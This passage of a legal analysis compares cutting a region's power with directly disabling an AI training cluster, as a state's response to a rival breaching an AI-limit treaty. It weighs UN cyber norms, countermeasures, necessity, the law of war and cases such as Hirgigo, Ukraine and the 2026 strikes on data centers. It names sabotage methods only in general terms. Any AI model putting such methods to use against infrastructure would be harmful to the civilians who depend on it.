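Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but other governments took years to do so formally. Britain named Russia's GRU in February 2020. That July, the EU imposed sanctions on Sandworm, partly for the attacks on Ukraine's grid. The United States charged GRU officers in October.

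The sanctions and the charges also covered NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Two short blackouts in Ukraine probably would not have led to either response on their own. Neither response needed norm 13(f), because the EU applied its own sanctions law and the prosecutors applied American criminal law. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

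### Later cases

Governments have since used the norm more directly. In July 2022, hackers disabled Albanian government websites and online services. Albania blamed Iran that September and broke off diplomatic relations. The White House said Iran had disregarded a peacetime norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, and added that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical infrastructure. The United States thus accepted Albania's view of what was critical. If allies did the same for a designated AI cluster, an attacker would gain little by arguing that the cluster was only a private computer site.

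The attack on Poland's power system in December 2025 drew the largest diplomatic response of any attack on a power system. On 13 July 2026, the EU blamed the 16th Centre of Russia's FSB for sabotage of Polish heat and power plants in its statement *Cyber / Russia*. Britain did the same. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* gives Static Tundra and Berserk Bear as other names for Centre 16. The EU and Britain therefore agreed with CERT Polska about who was responsible, while ESET and Dragos had pointed to Sandworm.

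The UK government says in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. This is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's calculation that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilized the grid. The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers, so the government may have confused heat with electricity.

Several of the July statements appealed to the UN norms, though none cited 13(f) by number:

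- The EU said all states, including Russia, should follow the UN framework and its norms.
- The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) described the EU's sanctions as a reaction to acts that violated both international law and established norms.
- NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called Russia's activities a threat to the alliance's security. The statement also urged Russia to stop disregarding agreed norms, reports Valente Rasquinho (2026), in *NATO'dan Rusya'nın siber faaliyetlerine kınama*.

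A week later, the EU came closest to citing norm 13(f). In its *EU Statement* (2026) on threats, it told the Global Mechanism that using hackers as proxies was contrary to the norm against targeting other states' critical infrastructure.

The EU and British sanctions announcements did not link any of those sanctioned to the attack on Poland. The EU listed nine people and four organizations, in what EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions. Britain listed 24 people and organizations, including GRU officers, people behind a program that steals passwords, and staff of a media company.

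The table compares how long governments took to attribute attacks. It omits the July 2026 attack on a British generator because Britain had not formally attributed it when the case became public.

| Attack | Formal attribution | Delay | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Britain, February 2020 | About 4 years 2 months | EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Britain, February 2020 | About 3 years 2 months | The same |
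| Albania, July 2022 (government services) | Albania and the United States, September 2022 | Under 8 weeks | Albania broke off relations with Iran |
| Poland, December 2025 | EU and Britain, July 2026 | About 6.5 months | Sanctions, not clearly tied to the attack |

### Whether the norm has made a difference

Plenty of evidence supports the view that the norm is empty. Russia helped write it, and Russian hackers then attacked power systems in 2015, 2016, 2022 and 2025. The United States promoted the UN norms and may have hacked the grid in Caracas. Holyrood reports that officials link hostile states to about 75 percent of incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, though some may have been spying, which the norm does not clearly cover. By 2019 ICT4Peace was asking governments to pledge publicly not to attack critical infrastructure, which suggests it did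 not think the norm was enough.

More modestly, norm 13(f) has helped other states judge a government's conduct and intentions, as the 2015 experts hoped norms would. A government that condemns Russia for attacking a power plant can cite a standard that Russia's own expert accepted, which is harder to dismiss as a Western invention. Condemnation has also become faster and broader. Other governments took four years to blame the GRU for the 2015 blackout, but the EU and Britain took less than seven months to blame the FSB for an attack that cut off nobody's power.

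The norm probably explains only a little of that change. Poland's allies had a stronger reason to respond because relations with Russia had collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and because Poland belongs to both the EU and NATO. They could have imposed the same sanctions without the norm. There is also no good evidence that the norm has stopped an attack, although a government that decided against one would probably not announce it.

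The norm therefore seems to have made the diplomatic consequences of an attack slightly worse. For Russia in 2026 the difference was small, since Britain alone had already sanctioned more than 3,400 targets over the war in Ukraine. A state with more trade and better relations would have more to lose by blacking out a rival's city to stop an AI project. It would probably also face consequences sooner if it meant the blackout as an open warning.

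## Peacetime law: cutting power compared with disabling a cluster

Norm 13(f) covers only cyberattacks that already break binding rules of international law. In peacetime the main rules are the bans on force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and the duty to respect sovereignty. A state that breaks one of them may still have a justification, such as an earlier breach by the other state.

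Suppose State A has signed a binding agreement that limits AI training, and then lets a company exceed the limit at a private cluster. State B, another party to the agreement, has two cyber operations ready:

- **The power cut:** hackers open breakers across the region that supplies the cluster, and half a million people lose electricity for a day.
- **The direct operation:** hackers disable the cluster's own computers for a day. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests one way to do this, disrupting the software that handles faulty chips.

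If neither operation destroys equipment, and the cluster has no backup power and no customers, cutting power and disabling the cluster each delay the training run by little more than a day. They differ mainly in how much they harm people and businesses outside the AI project.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber use of force. Governments broadly agree that this includes cyber operations that cause physical damage, injury or death, but they disagree about those that only stop things from working.

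By early 2026, 17 NATO members had published positions on such questions, according to ComplexDiscovery. The table applies five governments' tests to the hypothetical. The tests come from *Use of force* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online guide for lawyers. The last two columns are inferences from those tests.

| Government | What can count as force | The power cut | The direct operation |
|---|---|---|---|
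| Norway (2021) | Severe disruption to the functioning of the state, including through sabotage of a power grid | Possibly force | Unlikely |
| Ireland (2023) | Significant impairment of critical infrastructure | Possibly force | Only if the cluster is critical infrastructure |
| Italy (2021) | Physical damage, injury or death; loss of function alone is controversial | Unsettled | Unlikely |
| Poland (2022) | Effects like those of a conventional attack, such as lasting damage to a power plant | Probably not, unless people are hurt | Probably not |
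| United States (2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | Probably not, unless people are hurt | Probably not |

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* analyzes a hypothetical attack much like B's power cut. An intelligence service cuts power to tens of thousands of households, many of them for days, without injuring anyone or damaging anything. *Scenario 03* considers it doubtful that this would be a use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, by contrast, gives disruption of an electric grid as an example of physical damage, although opening a breaker damages nothing.

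B cannot count on an outage hurting nobody, since even the smaller Moore County blackout led to a death. Australia holds that states should consider the indirect consequences they could reasonably expect, as well as the direct ones. With half a million people without power, B would have to expect that somebody might die, which would strengthen A's claim even under the American test. Disabling the cluster directly carries no similar risk.

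Some governments also consider economic losses when judging whether an act is a use of force. The Netherlands does not rule out that a very serious financial or economic impact could qualify, and Denmark gives the example of a malfunctioning financial system, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. A day without power in one region would do far less harm than that, and the loss of a day's training at one company would do much less still.

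The ban also covers threats, which complicates deterrence. Finland holds that threatening a sufficiently serious cyberattack can break the Charter if the threat is precise and directed at another state. If a regional blackout counts as force, B could break the law just by threatening to black out A's region unless the training stops. A threat to pause the cluster is easier to defend legally.

B could not plausibly claim self-defense, which requires an armed attack (the gravest form of force), or at least an imminent one. American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who studied sabotage of China's AI development for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, think AI development is extremely unlikely to qualify.

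A might claim self-defense in return. Norway says that severely disabling critical infrastructure may be an armed attack, while France doesn't count a use of force as an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. Once the power is back, A would also struggle to show that it needed force to stop the attack. These are reasons for A not to retaliate with missiles, but the US Defense Department reminds its lawyers that the target of an operation may judge it differently from the state that carried it out.

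### Coercive intervention and sovereignty

To be unlawful, an intervention must be coercive and concern a matter the target state is entitled to decide for itself. The *Tallinn Manual* adds that a coercive operation can break this rule even if it fails to change the target's behavior.

The AI agreement helps B with the second element, equally in both versions. How a country develops AI is normally its own affair, but A has promised the other parties to limit training, so it is harder for A to say that the limit is none of their business.

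Whether an operation is coercive depends largely on its purpose. If B says the lights will stay off until A stops the run, the purpose is plain. If B disables the cluster directly, it could offer the shaky defense that it was only preventing the run, not asking A to decide anything. Corn and Jensen write that sabotage may be coercive if it is meant to deprive a state of a protected prerogative, though they also think carefully designed operations could avoid breaking the rule.

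The two operations differ more clearly on sovereignty. *Scenario 03* calls it controversial whether a reversible outage violates sovereignty. Those who think it does argue that the outage disrupts people's lives and that the government has to send emergency crews and generators, which leaves it less free to conduct its other affairs. A regional blackout would have both effects in A, whereas the company's engineers would deal with a stopped cluster.

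The United States takes a narrower view of sovereignty. *International Law and Cyberspace* (Visek, 2024) cites a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, who said that remote cyber operations on another state's territory do not automatically break international law, particularly when they have little or no effect. Leaving half a million people without electricity is more than a minimal effect, and stopping a very expensive cluster for a day may be too, so B should have a justification ready for both operations.

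### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful, but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply with its legal obligations. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, and Brazil questions whether all the rules on countermeasures are established law, but most governments that have published a position rely on them.

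B can take countermeasures only in response to an earlier breach by its rival, and without the agreement there would probably be none. Corn and Jensen conclude that AI research in most cases is not an unlawful intervention against other states, so a rival's progress does not by itself permit countermeasures. B must also be right about the facts. The International Law Commission (2001) warned in a draft of its commentary that a state acting on a mistaken belief does so at its own risk. If B disabled a cluster that was only running weather forecasts, B would be the state that had broken the law.

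**Force.** Countermeasures may not involve force at all. If the power cut crosses that threshold, B loses this justification entirely, however serious A's breach.

**Reversibility.** Countermeasures should, as far as possible, let the two states return to normal once the wrongdoer complies. Crews can restore the grid after the power cut by closing the breakers, but any deaths or spoiled pharmacy medicines can't be reversed. The Commission accepted in its draft that countermeasures may "unavoidably" cause some irreversible collateral damage. But B could hardly call this damage unavoidable, because it had another way to stop the run for the same length of time.

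Disabling the cluster directly is reversible if the computers restart and the checkpoints survive. Erasing every copy of the model would be much harder to defend, unless the agreement required A to delete it.

**Proportionality.** A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake. Two cases in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* point in different directions for B:

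- France stopped an American airline from changing to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States responded by suspending Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted a response harsher than the original breach, partly because an important principle was at stake. B could likewise argue that a limit on dangerous AI matters more than a day's lost business.
- Hungary wrongly abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource and had continuing ecological effects.

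The Danube case shows that a court may consider what else the response damages, beyond the value of the broken promise, though the match is imperfect because B has no share in A's grid. The Commission also notes that a clearly disproportionate measure may look like punishment, which countermeasures must never be. B's power cut risks looking like punishment because it would disrupt half a million lives to delay one company by a day.

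**Human rights.** Countermeasures may not affect obligations that protect fundamental human rights. To explain this limit, the Commission cites a UN committee that distinguished pressure on a country's leaders from suffering inflicted on its most vulnerable people. A short outage on a mild day might not seriously harm anyone, but a day without heating in January, with hospitals on generators and water pumps stopped, would put lives at risk. Disabling the cluster directly puts pressure on the company and the government without cutting power to people's homes.

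Before taking countermeasures, B should normally demand that A comply, announce the measures and offer to negotiate. Britain's position in the Cyber Policy Portal is that notice is not always required, especially if it would expose secret cyber capabilities. This exception helps B whether it cuts power or disables the cluster, but skipping the warning is worse for the public in a power cut. A hospital that knows when the power will fail can postpone surgery and fill its fuel tanks, but a utility that knows can send crews to its substations and make the attack pointless.

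Preparation creates another problem, because B may have to break into a network months ahead, as the attackers did in Ukraine. Austria says in its statement in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures* that a state cannot use the law of responsibility to justify planting "logic bombs", hidden code that can later do damage, before the other side has done anything wrong. B would face this objection whichever network it entered, but code hidden in a utility's network also puts every customer at risk if it goes off by accident.

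### Who may respond

B is a party to the agreement, and the Articles treat every party to a treaty as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example. An agreement to limit AI would probably qualify if each member had accepted limits because the others did.

A state outside the agreement has a weaker case. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, argues that uninjured states may not take countermeasures on another state's behalf, though they may help the injured state take its own. Delerue finds only six countries that clearly support some form of countermeasures by uninjured states: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. France rejects the idea, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. A small member of the agreement would therefore be on safer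 legal ground asking a cyber power for technical help than asking it to carry out the attack.

### Necessity

If A had never joined the agreement, B might plead necessity, which does not depend on a breach by A. B must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and its act must be the only way to protect that interest and must not seriously impair an essential interest of A. The plea also fails if B helped create the danger. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* quotes James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, as placing necessity at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates.

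The International Law Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Oil visibly threatened the coast, and after other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The bombing destroyed little of value, and no government protested.

An AI training run fits these conditions less easily. The danger can be distant if it is certain, and some scientific uncertainty is allowed. But fear that something may go wrong is not enough, and experts disagree about whether any particular run would produce a dangerous system. If B were racing to build the same kind of AI, A could say that B had contributed to the danger.

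Even if B could prove the danger, the power cut would probably fail the other tests. It is not the only way to stop the run, since the direct operation could also do so, and electricity for half a million people is surely an essential interest of A. The direct operation is more likely to pass, but B would still have to explain why inspections, sanctions or negotiations could not have worked in time.

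### Treaty consent and the Security Council

The parties could settle much of this in advance by writing permission into the agreement. States can agree on special consequences for a breach, as the International Law Commission explains in its general commentary. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence permits cyber sabotage in this way, but it does not clearly cover power stations. A government that signed it could argue that it had agreed to the sabotage of a data center but not to a blackout in one of its cities. Drafters who want to permit power cuts should therefore mention them explicitly in the treaty.

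Consent binds only the states that gave it, so it could not justify the draft treaty's permission to act against non-members. A treaty can also narrow B's options. The draft normally puts other steps before force, and B could not ignore a dispute procedure it had accepted.

Consent to force is the most doubtful part. A foreign military operation does not break the ban on the use of force if the state where it takes place agrees to it. But lawyers often describe the ban as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by treaty. If A had consented years earlier but objected when the attack came, B would be relying on the earlier consent despite A's current objection. This is less of a problem for a direct operation that does not use force, which is another reason to prefer one.

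The UN Security Council can authorize measures under Chapter VII of the Charter, including force, if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Its approval would make either operation much easier to defend legally, and it could attach conditions, such as a warning to hospitals. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a resolution, as can Russia, Britain and France. The Council is therefore a realistic route only against a country that none of the five wants to protect.

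### Neighbors on the same grid

Electricity grids cross borders, and in April 2025 the failure in Spain also blacked out Portugal. B's power cut could likewise spread to State C, which has kept every promise it made.

A's breach does not excuse B for wronging C. The International Law Commission explained in its 2001 draft that a countermeasure removes wrongfulness only between the injured state and the wrongdoer. If the outage violates C's sovereignty, B is responsible to C, and C could take countermeasures against B. A's consent would not excuse B either, because A cannot agree to a blackout in C.

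Not every loss in C gives it a legal claim. The Commission gives the example of a suspended trade agreement that drives some companies out of business. Third states may have to accept such losses if nobody owed them a duty to prevent them. By the same reasoning, C probably could not complain if its factories paid more for electricity because A had stopped exporting it. C would have a stronger complaint about a blackout in its own cities. B could reply that it never meant to affect C, but it chose to attack a network whose connections were public knowledge. A court may also consider the effect on other states when judging whether B's response to A was proportionate.

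Disabling a cluster directly can also affect other countries. The Cyber Law Toolkit records that in February 2022, malware aimed at the Viasat satellite network disabled modems in Ukraine and cut off users elsewhere in Europe. Shutting down a large cluster also suddenly removes a heavy load from the grid. Virginia's grid kept running when it lost 3,800 megawatts of load in July 2026, so losing one cluster is unlikely to cause a regional failure, though a weaker grid might have more trouble.

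### Which act is easier to defend

The direct operation is easier to defend on these facts. It stops the same training for the same time, and nearly all the harm falls on the project that is breaking the agreement. If both options were really available, B would have no good legal justification for cutting off half a million people's electricity instead of stopping the computers.

The answer could change if the cluster had its own plant or substation. Hackers could then switch off the power without affecting anybody else, and the cut would be about as easy to defend legally as pausing the computing. Cutting the power would be the better choice if the only possible operation against the cluster itself would burn out the chips or release malware that might spread. But B would have to switch the plant off without wrecking it, since Poland's position paper gives lasting damage to a power plant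 as an example of force.

If the cluster also ran AI services for hospitals or banks, cutting its power would harm outsiders even if no other site lost electricity. A direct operation could in principle stop only the training, so B would again have reason to prefer it if its hackers could be that precise.

A longer delay makes both operations harder to justify legally. A one-day pause is the easiest to justify, but it is far short of the six months that Delaney counts as success. If B destroyed transformers or chips to gain that time, either attack would probably count as a use of force. A use of force cannot be a countermeasure, so B would then need the Security Council's approval or A's valid consent.

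## The law of war: power stations and data centers as targets

Once two states are at war, each may destroy things that it could not lawfully damage as a peacetime countermeasure, including transformers and AI chips, but the law of war limits which ones. That law binds both sides equally from the first strike, whoever started the fighting. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that Iran's bombardment of two Gulf states in 2026 itself started an armed conflict with them. A state that bombed a rival's AI cluster in peacetime would likewise start a conflict and would have to justify both the decision to attack and the choice of target.

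### The tests for a lawful target

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective, meaning an object that a warring state may lawfully attack. The object has to meet two conditions:

1. It contributes effectively to military action, whether through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

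"Purpose" means intended future use. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and the law has no separate category for objects that soldiers and civilians share. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law, and the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* uses almost the same words.

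The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target and choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the protocol requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

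Proportionality is hard to apply because it requires comparing two unlike things, military advantage and civilian injury. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently. It proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

Governments also disagree about what counts as "military action". *When the lights go out* (Giorgou and Zeith, 2023), by two lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), requires a close connection to the fighting, as when a power station supplies a barracks, an air-defense radar or a munitions factory. The American manual also includes objects that sustain the enemy's ability to wage war. On that reading, an AI company whose profits helped pay for a war might be a target even if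 no soldier used its models.

### The Hirgigo power station

One of the few rulings on the bombing of a power station comes from the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. On 28 May 2000, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on Eritrea's new Hirgigo plant, about ten kilometers from the port of Massawa, and seriously damaged it. The plant was fully built but still being tested. Eritrea claimed compensation, but a majority of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission rejected the claim in the *Partial Award* of December 2005.

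The majority held that power stations usually qualify as military objectives, because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. They made an exception for a station that the attacker knows, or should know, is separate from the general grid and supplies only hospitals or other users that cannot affect the war.

Eritrea argued that its forces had their own generators and that its Defense Ministry used at most 4 percent of the country's non-military power supply. This did not persuade the majority, because Massawa had a naval base and they saw Hirgigo as the intended replacement for the old, failing plant that supplied the town. They found that this future use was enough to meet the first condition.

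The majority counted economic loss toward military advantage. Ethiopia was trying to force Eritrea to end the war, and the majority thought few military advantages could be more evident than effective pressure to do so. Hans van Houtte, the commission's president, disagreed in a separate opinion, writing that neither economic loss nor a better chance of negotiations turns a civilian object into a military objective. He also pointed out that Ethiopia had never bombed the port or the old plant that was supplying it.

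Van Houtte has the better argument about pressure. If the enemy's wish to stop fighting counts as a military advantage, almost any painful loss would meet the second condition. Giorgou and Zeith also reject attacks meant to force an enemy to negotiate. The majority's point about the naval base is stronger because it concerns a military use of power, though the plant was not yet supplying the base. The award remains contested, and *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission’s Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025) singles out its reading of Article 52(2).

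The award gives little guidance on civilians who lose their electricity. The majority never considered proportionality because Eritrea alleged no civilian casualties and they regarded the damaged plant as a military objective. Van Houtte found the attack disproportionate, partly because of the benefits civilians had expected from the plant.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was stricter about attacks on water supplies. Ethiopian aircraft bombed a reservoir at Harsile, a vital source of drinking water for the desert city of Assab, in February 1999 and June 2000. The Commission found the attacks unlawful even though they did not destroy the reservoir. Customary law forbids attacks on drinking water that civilians need to survive if the purpose is to deny that water to the enemy.

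Giorgou and Zeith think this protection extends to energy equipment that water systems cannot work without. But the ban the commission applied depends on the attacker's purpose. A state that blacked out a city to stop an AI cluster would not be trying to cut off the water, so the pumps' failure would matter mainly as civilian harm to be weighed under the proportionality rule.

### Serbia and Ukraine

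The ICTY committee reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and recommended that the prosecutor open no investigation. But it found that belonging to a broad category such as "military-industrial infrastructure" is not enough to justify attacking a target, since each target has to meet both conditions. NATO hit one transformer station because it supplied power to the network that coordinated Yugoslavia's air defenses, and another because it supplied a military operations center.

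The committee discussed the stations because NATO hit them on the same night as Serbian state television, where the strike killed between 10 and 17 people. Broadcasts reportedly resumed within hours, and the committee acknowledged that this raised a question about how much military advantage NATO had gained. It still found the casualties not clearly disproportionate, because it assessed the strike as part of a wider attack on Yugoslavia's command network. A strike that blacked out a city but stopped an AI cluster for only an evening would raise the same question about military advantage.

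The committee did not examine the blackouts across Serbia as a separate incident, so its report is good legal support for attacking a transformer station with a known military customer but weak support for shutting down a national grid.

The International Criminal Court has since considered attacks on a whole grid. In March 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. The court's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024) announced two more that June, for Sergei Shoigu, the former defense minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The warrants cover strikes on Ukraine's electricity system from October 2022 to at least March 2023.

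*Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* lists three alleged crimes in the March warrants: attacking civilian objects, causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and inhumane acts as a crime against humanity. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects. For installations that may have been military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm was "clearly excessive", Courthouse News reports. They used the same words in June, according to RFE/RL's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrants For Russia's Ex-Defense Minister Shoigu, Top General Gerasimov*.

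Russia maintains that Ukraine's energy infrastructure is a legitimate military target, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Russia’s Shoigu and Gerasimov*. No trial has tested that defense, and a warrant requires far less proof than a conviction. But under the judges' second finding, the strikes could be crimes even if Russia is right about some of the installations. The judges considered a campaign of about five months against a whole country's grid, so the warrants are a weaker guide to the legality of a single strike on one substation.

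### The 2026 threat to Iran's power plants

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas. On 21 March President Trump threatened to "obliterate" Iran's power plants, starting with the biggest, unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours. He extended the deadline twice, according to *Is it a war crime to bomb civilian infrastructure* (Jacobson and Weyand, 2026). On 1 April he threatened to hit every Iranian power plant "very hard and probably simultaneously".

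This dispute was about a threat, at least at first. On 30 March Trump said that American forces had "purposefully" not yet targeted such sites, and a two-week ceasefire followed in April. It is unclear whether anyone struck a power plant in the days before the ceasefire or in later fighting.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defended such strikes as lawful in Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran’s power plants is lawful*. He argues that Iran's armed forces depend on the same grid as civilians. As indirect evidence, he cites a study of American bases, which get most of their electricity from the commercial grid, and American reports that Iranian units were operating from populated areas.

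Dunlap adds that power plants also help to finance the war, because the Revolutionary Guards run a business empire that includes construction, ports and telecommunications. This argument depends on the broad American reading of "military action", which he acknowledges is controversial.

Dunlap follows the Defense Department's manual on proportionality. Under the manual, attackers must count deaths they expect very soon after the strike, for example in a hospital that loses power, but they may leave out "remote" harms. The manual's reasons are that remote harms are hard to predict and that the government in control of the civilians has the main duty to protect them. Giorgou and Zeith would also count the indirect harm to civilians from losing electricity.

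The outcome would often depend on which of these views is right. In Iraq in 1991, disease seems to have killed far more civilians in the months after the bombing than the bombs did. An attacker who may ignore remote harms could leave out most of the deaths from disease. The manual's point about prediction is weaker than it was in 1991, because planners now know what happened in Iraq.

Dunlap's other argument relies on reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law of war. He cites Iran's attacks on neutral ships and on civilian sites in the Gulf. Additional Protocol I bans reprisals against civilian objects, but the three countries fighting this war never joined it.

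After the ceasefire, Dunlap qualified his case in Lawfire's *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid*. He wrote that a reprisal was not justified while the two sides were negotiating, and that no legal argument could support Trump's threat that "a whole civilization will die tonight". He also suggested stopping a plant's output, possibly by cyber means, without destroying its generators.

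Several legal scholars told Jacobson and Weyand that the threatened attacks could be war crimes. Milena Sterio of Cleveland State University accepted that a plant with a military use might be a lawful target, but said the harm of cutting power to thousands of people could outweigh the military advantage. Stuart Ford of the University of Illinois Chicago said that proportionality matters only if the attacker is actually seeking a military advantage. If the aim is to punish civilians, the attack is unlawful whatever else the plant supplies. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, objected that Trump had made a blanket threat without considering which plants were civilian.

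The critics have the stronger case against the threat Trump made. He presented it as a way to reopen the strait and later as retribution, and neither purpose depends on what a particular plant supplies. Dunlap makes a reasonable case for hitting individual plants when planners have evidence that those plants supply military customers, but that case is hard to extend to every plant in Iran. A threat to cut power to a rival's cities until its government stopped a training run would face the same objection.

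### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and firefighting did further damage. Soon afterward, a drone damaged a third Amazon data center, in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, counts all three as targets, but Klonowska and Schmitt cite reports that the drone in Bahrain struck near the data center.

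*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) reports that people in the Emirates could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and that the outages also affected payments, transport and logistics. The Emirati sites were still disrupted on 11 March, ten days after the strikes, and the date of full recovery is unclear. Even so, the disruption lasted longer than any outage that hackers are known to have caused at a power company. Some services probably continued or moved elsewhere during that time, so the disruption does not mean that every computer was off for ten days.

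On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to Moffet and Travers in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*.

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Amazon sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. That is a poor defense, because an attacker has to establish what a target does before striking it. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using the sites. The United States also generally requires its cloud providers to keep government data inside the country or on Defense Department premises. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one in the future. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes.

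A data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI contributes to military action. Klonowska and Schmitt write that having trained a military model in the past is not enough to make a data center a lawful target. Once the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, bombing the cluster that trained it may no longer bring any military advantage.

It is less clear how far "purpose" covers a cluster that the armed forces have not used yet. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy at West Point, suggests that a military contract, or computers with exceptional processing power, may be enough to show an intended military use. Klonowska and Schmitt, however, say that the contract itself does not matter and that future military use has to be certain.

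The higher bar is closer to the presumption that doubtful objects are civilian. Nearly any large AI cluster has enough computing power to interest an army, so most of them would be targets if computing power alone were enough. A government that attacked a commercial training run because it feared superintelligence would struggle to meet the higher bar, unless it had evidence that the rival's armed forces were going to use the model.

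Writers also disagree about how the law treats an attack on a data center whose work could continue elsewhere. *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that if an army has several alternatives, destroying one data center may bring no definite military advantage, in which case it would not be a lawful target. *Clouds of war* says the advantage must be assessed without considering backups. Klonowska and Schmitt hold that the site is still a military objective, but that hitting it brings only a small advantage and so justifies less civilian harm. On that view, halting a training run that could move to another site within days would justify very little civilian harm.

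**Civilian servers in a shared building.** If an army uses part of a commercial data center, the whole building generally becomes a military objective. Just Security describes two views of what happens to the civilian servers inside:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective. The attacker does not have to count damage to its civilian servers as civilian harm.
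- The ICRC holds that the attacker must count those servers under proportionality and take feasible precautions to spare them. That could mean a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

Under both views, attackers must count foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building, for instance if a hospital loses a critical service, but not mere inconvenience, such as trouble checking a bank balance. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers.

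An attacker may not know what it is putting at risk because, as Buzatu explains, cloud companies move work between sites and keep outsiders from seeing what runs where. A cluster that trains one company's models may be easier to assess than a general cloud site, but the attacker would still have to find out whether the cluster also runs services for the public.

### When switching something off is an "attack"

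The rules on proportionality and on distinguishing civilian from military targets, and most of the detailed precautions, apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence. A missile strike on a power station is plainly an attack, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether a cyber operation that only stops something from working counts as one.

The ICRC says that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whatever the method. One of its arguments is that Article 52(2) mentions "neutralization" as well as destruction, which would make little sense if only physical damage mattered. France took a similar position in 2019, counting an operation as an attack if it stops the target from providing its service, even temporarily or reversibly.

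Israel takes a narrower view. Roy Schöndorf, then a deputy attorney general, said in 2020 that loss of function without physical damage is not enough to count as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts took a position in between and would count loss of function if restoring it required replacing physical parts.

Hackers who paused an AI cluster for a day without damaging anything would therefore be carrying out an attack in the French view but not in the Israeli view. Under the Israeli view, they could pause even a purely civilian cluster, though bombing it would be illegal.

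The narrow view offers less of a defense to hackers who black out a city by opening its breakers. The *Tallinn Manual* also counts the consequences an attacker should expect, so a blackout likely to kill hospital patients can be an attack even if the breakers are undamaged. A brief power cut to a single site would rarely have such consequences.

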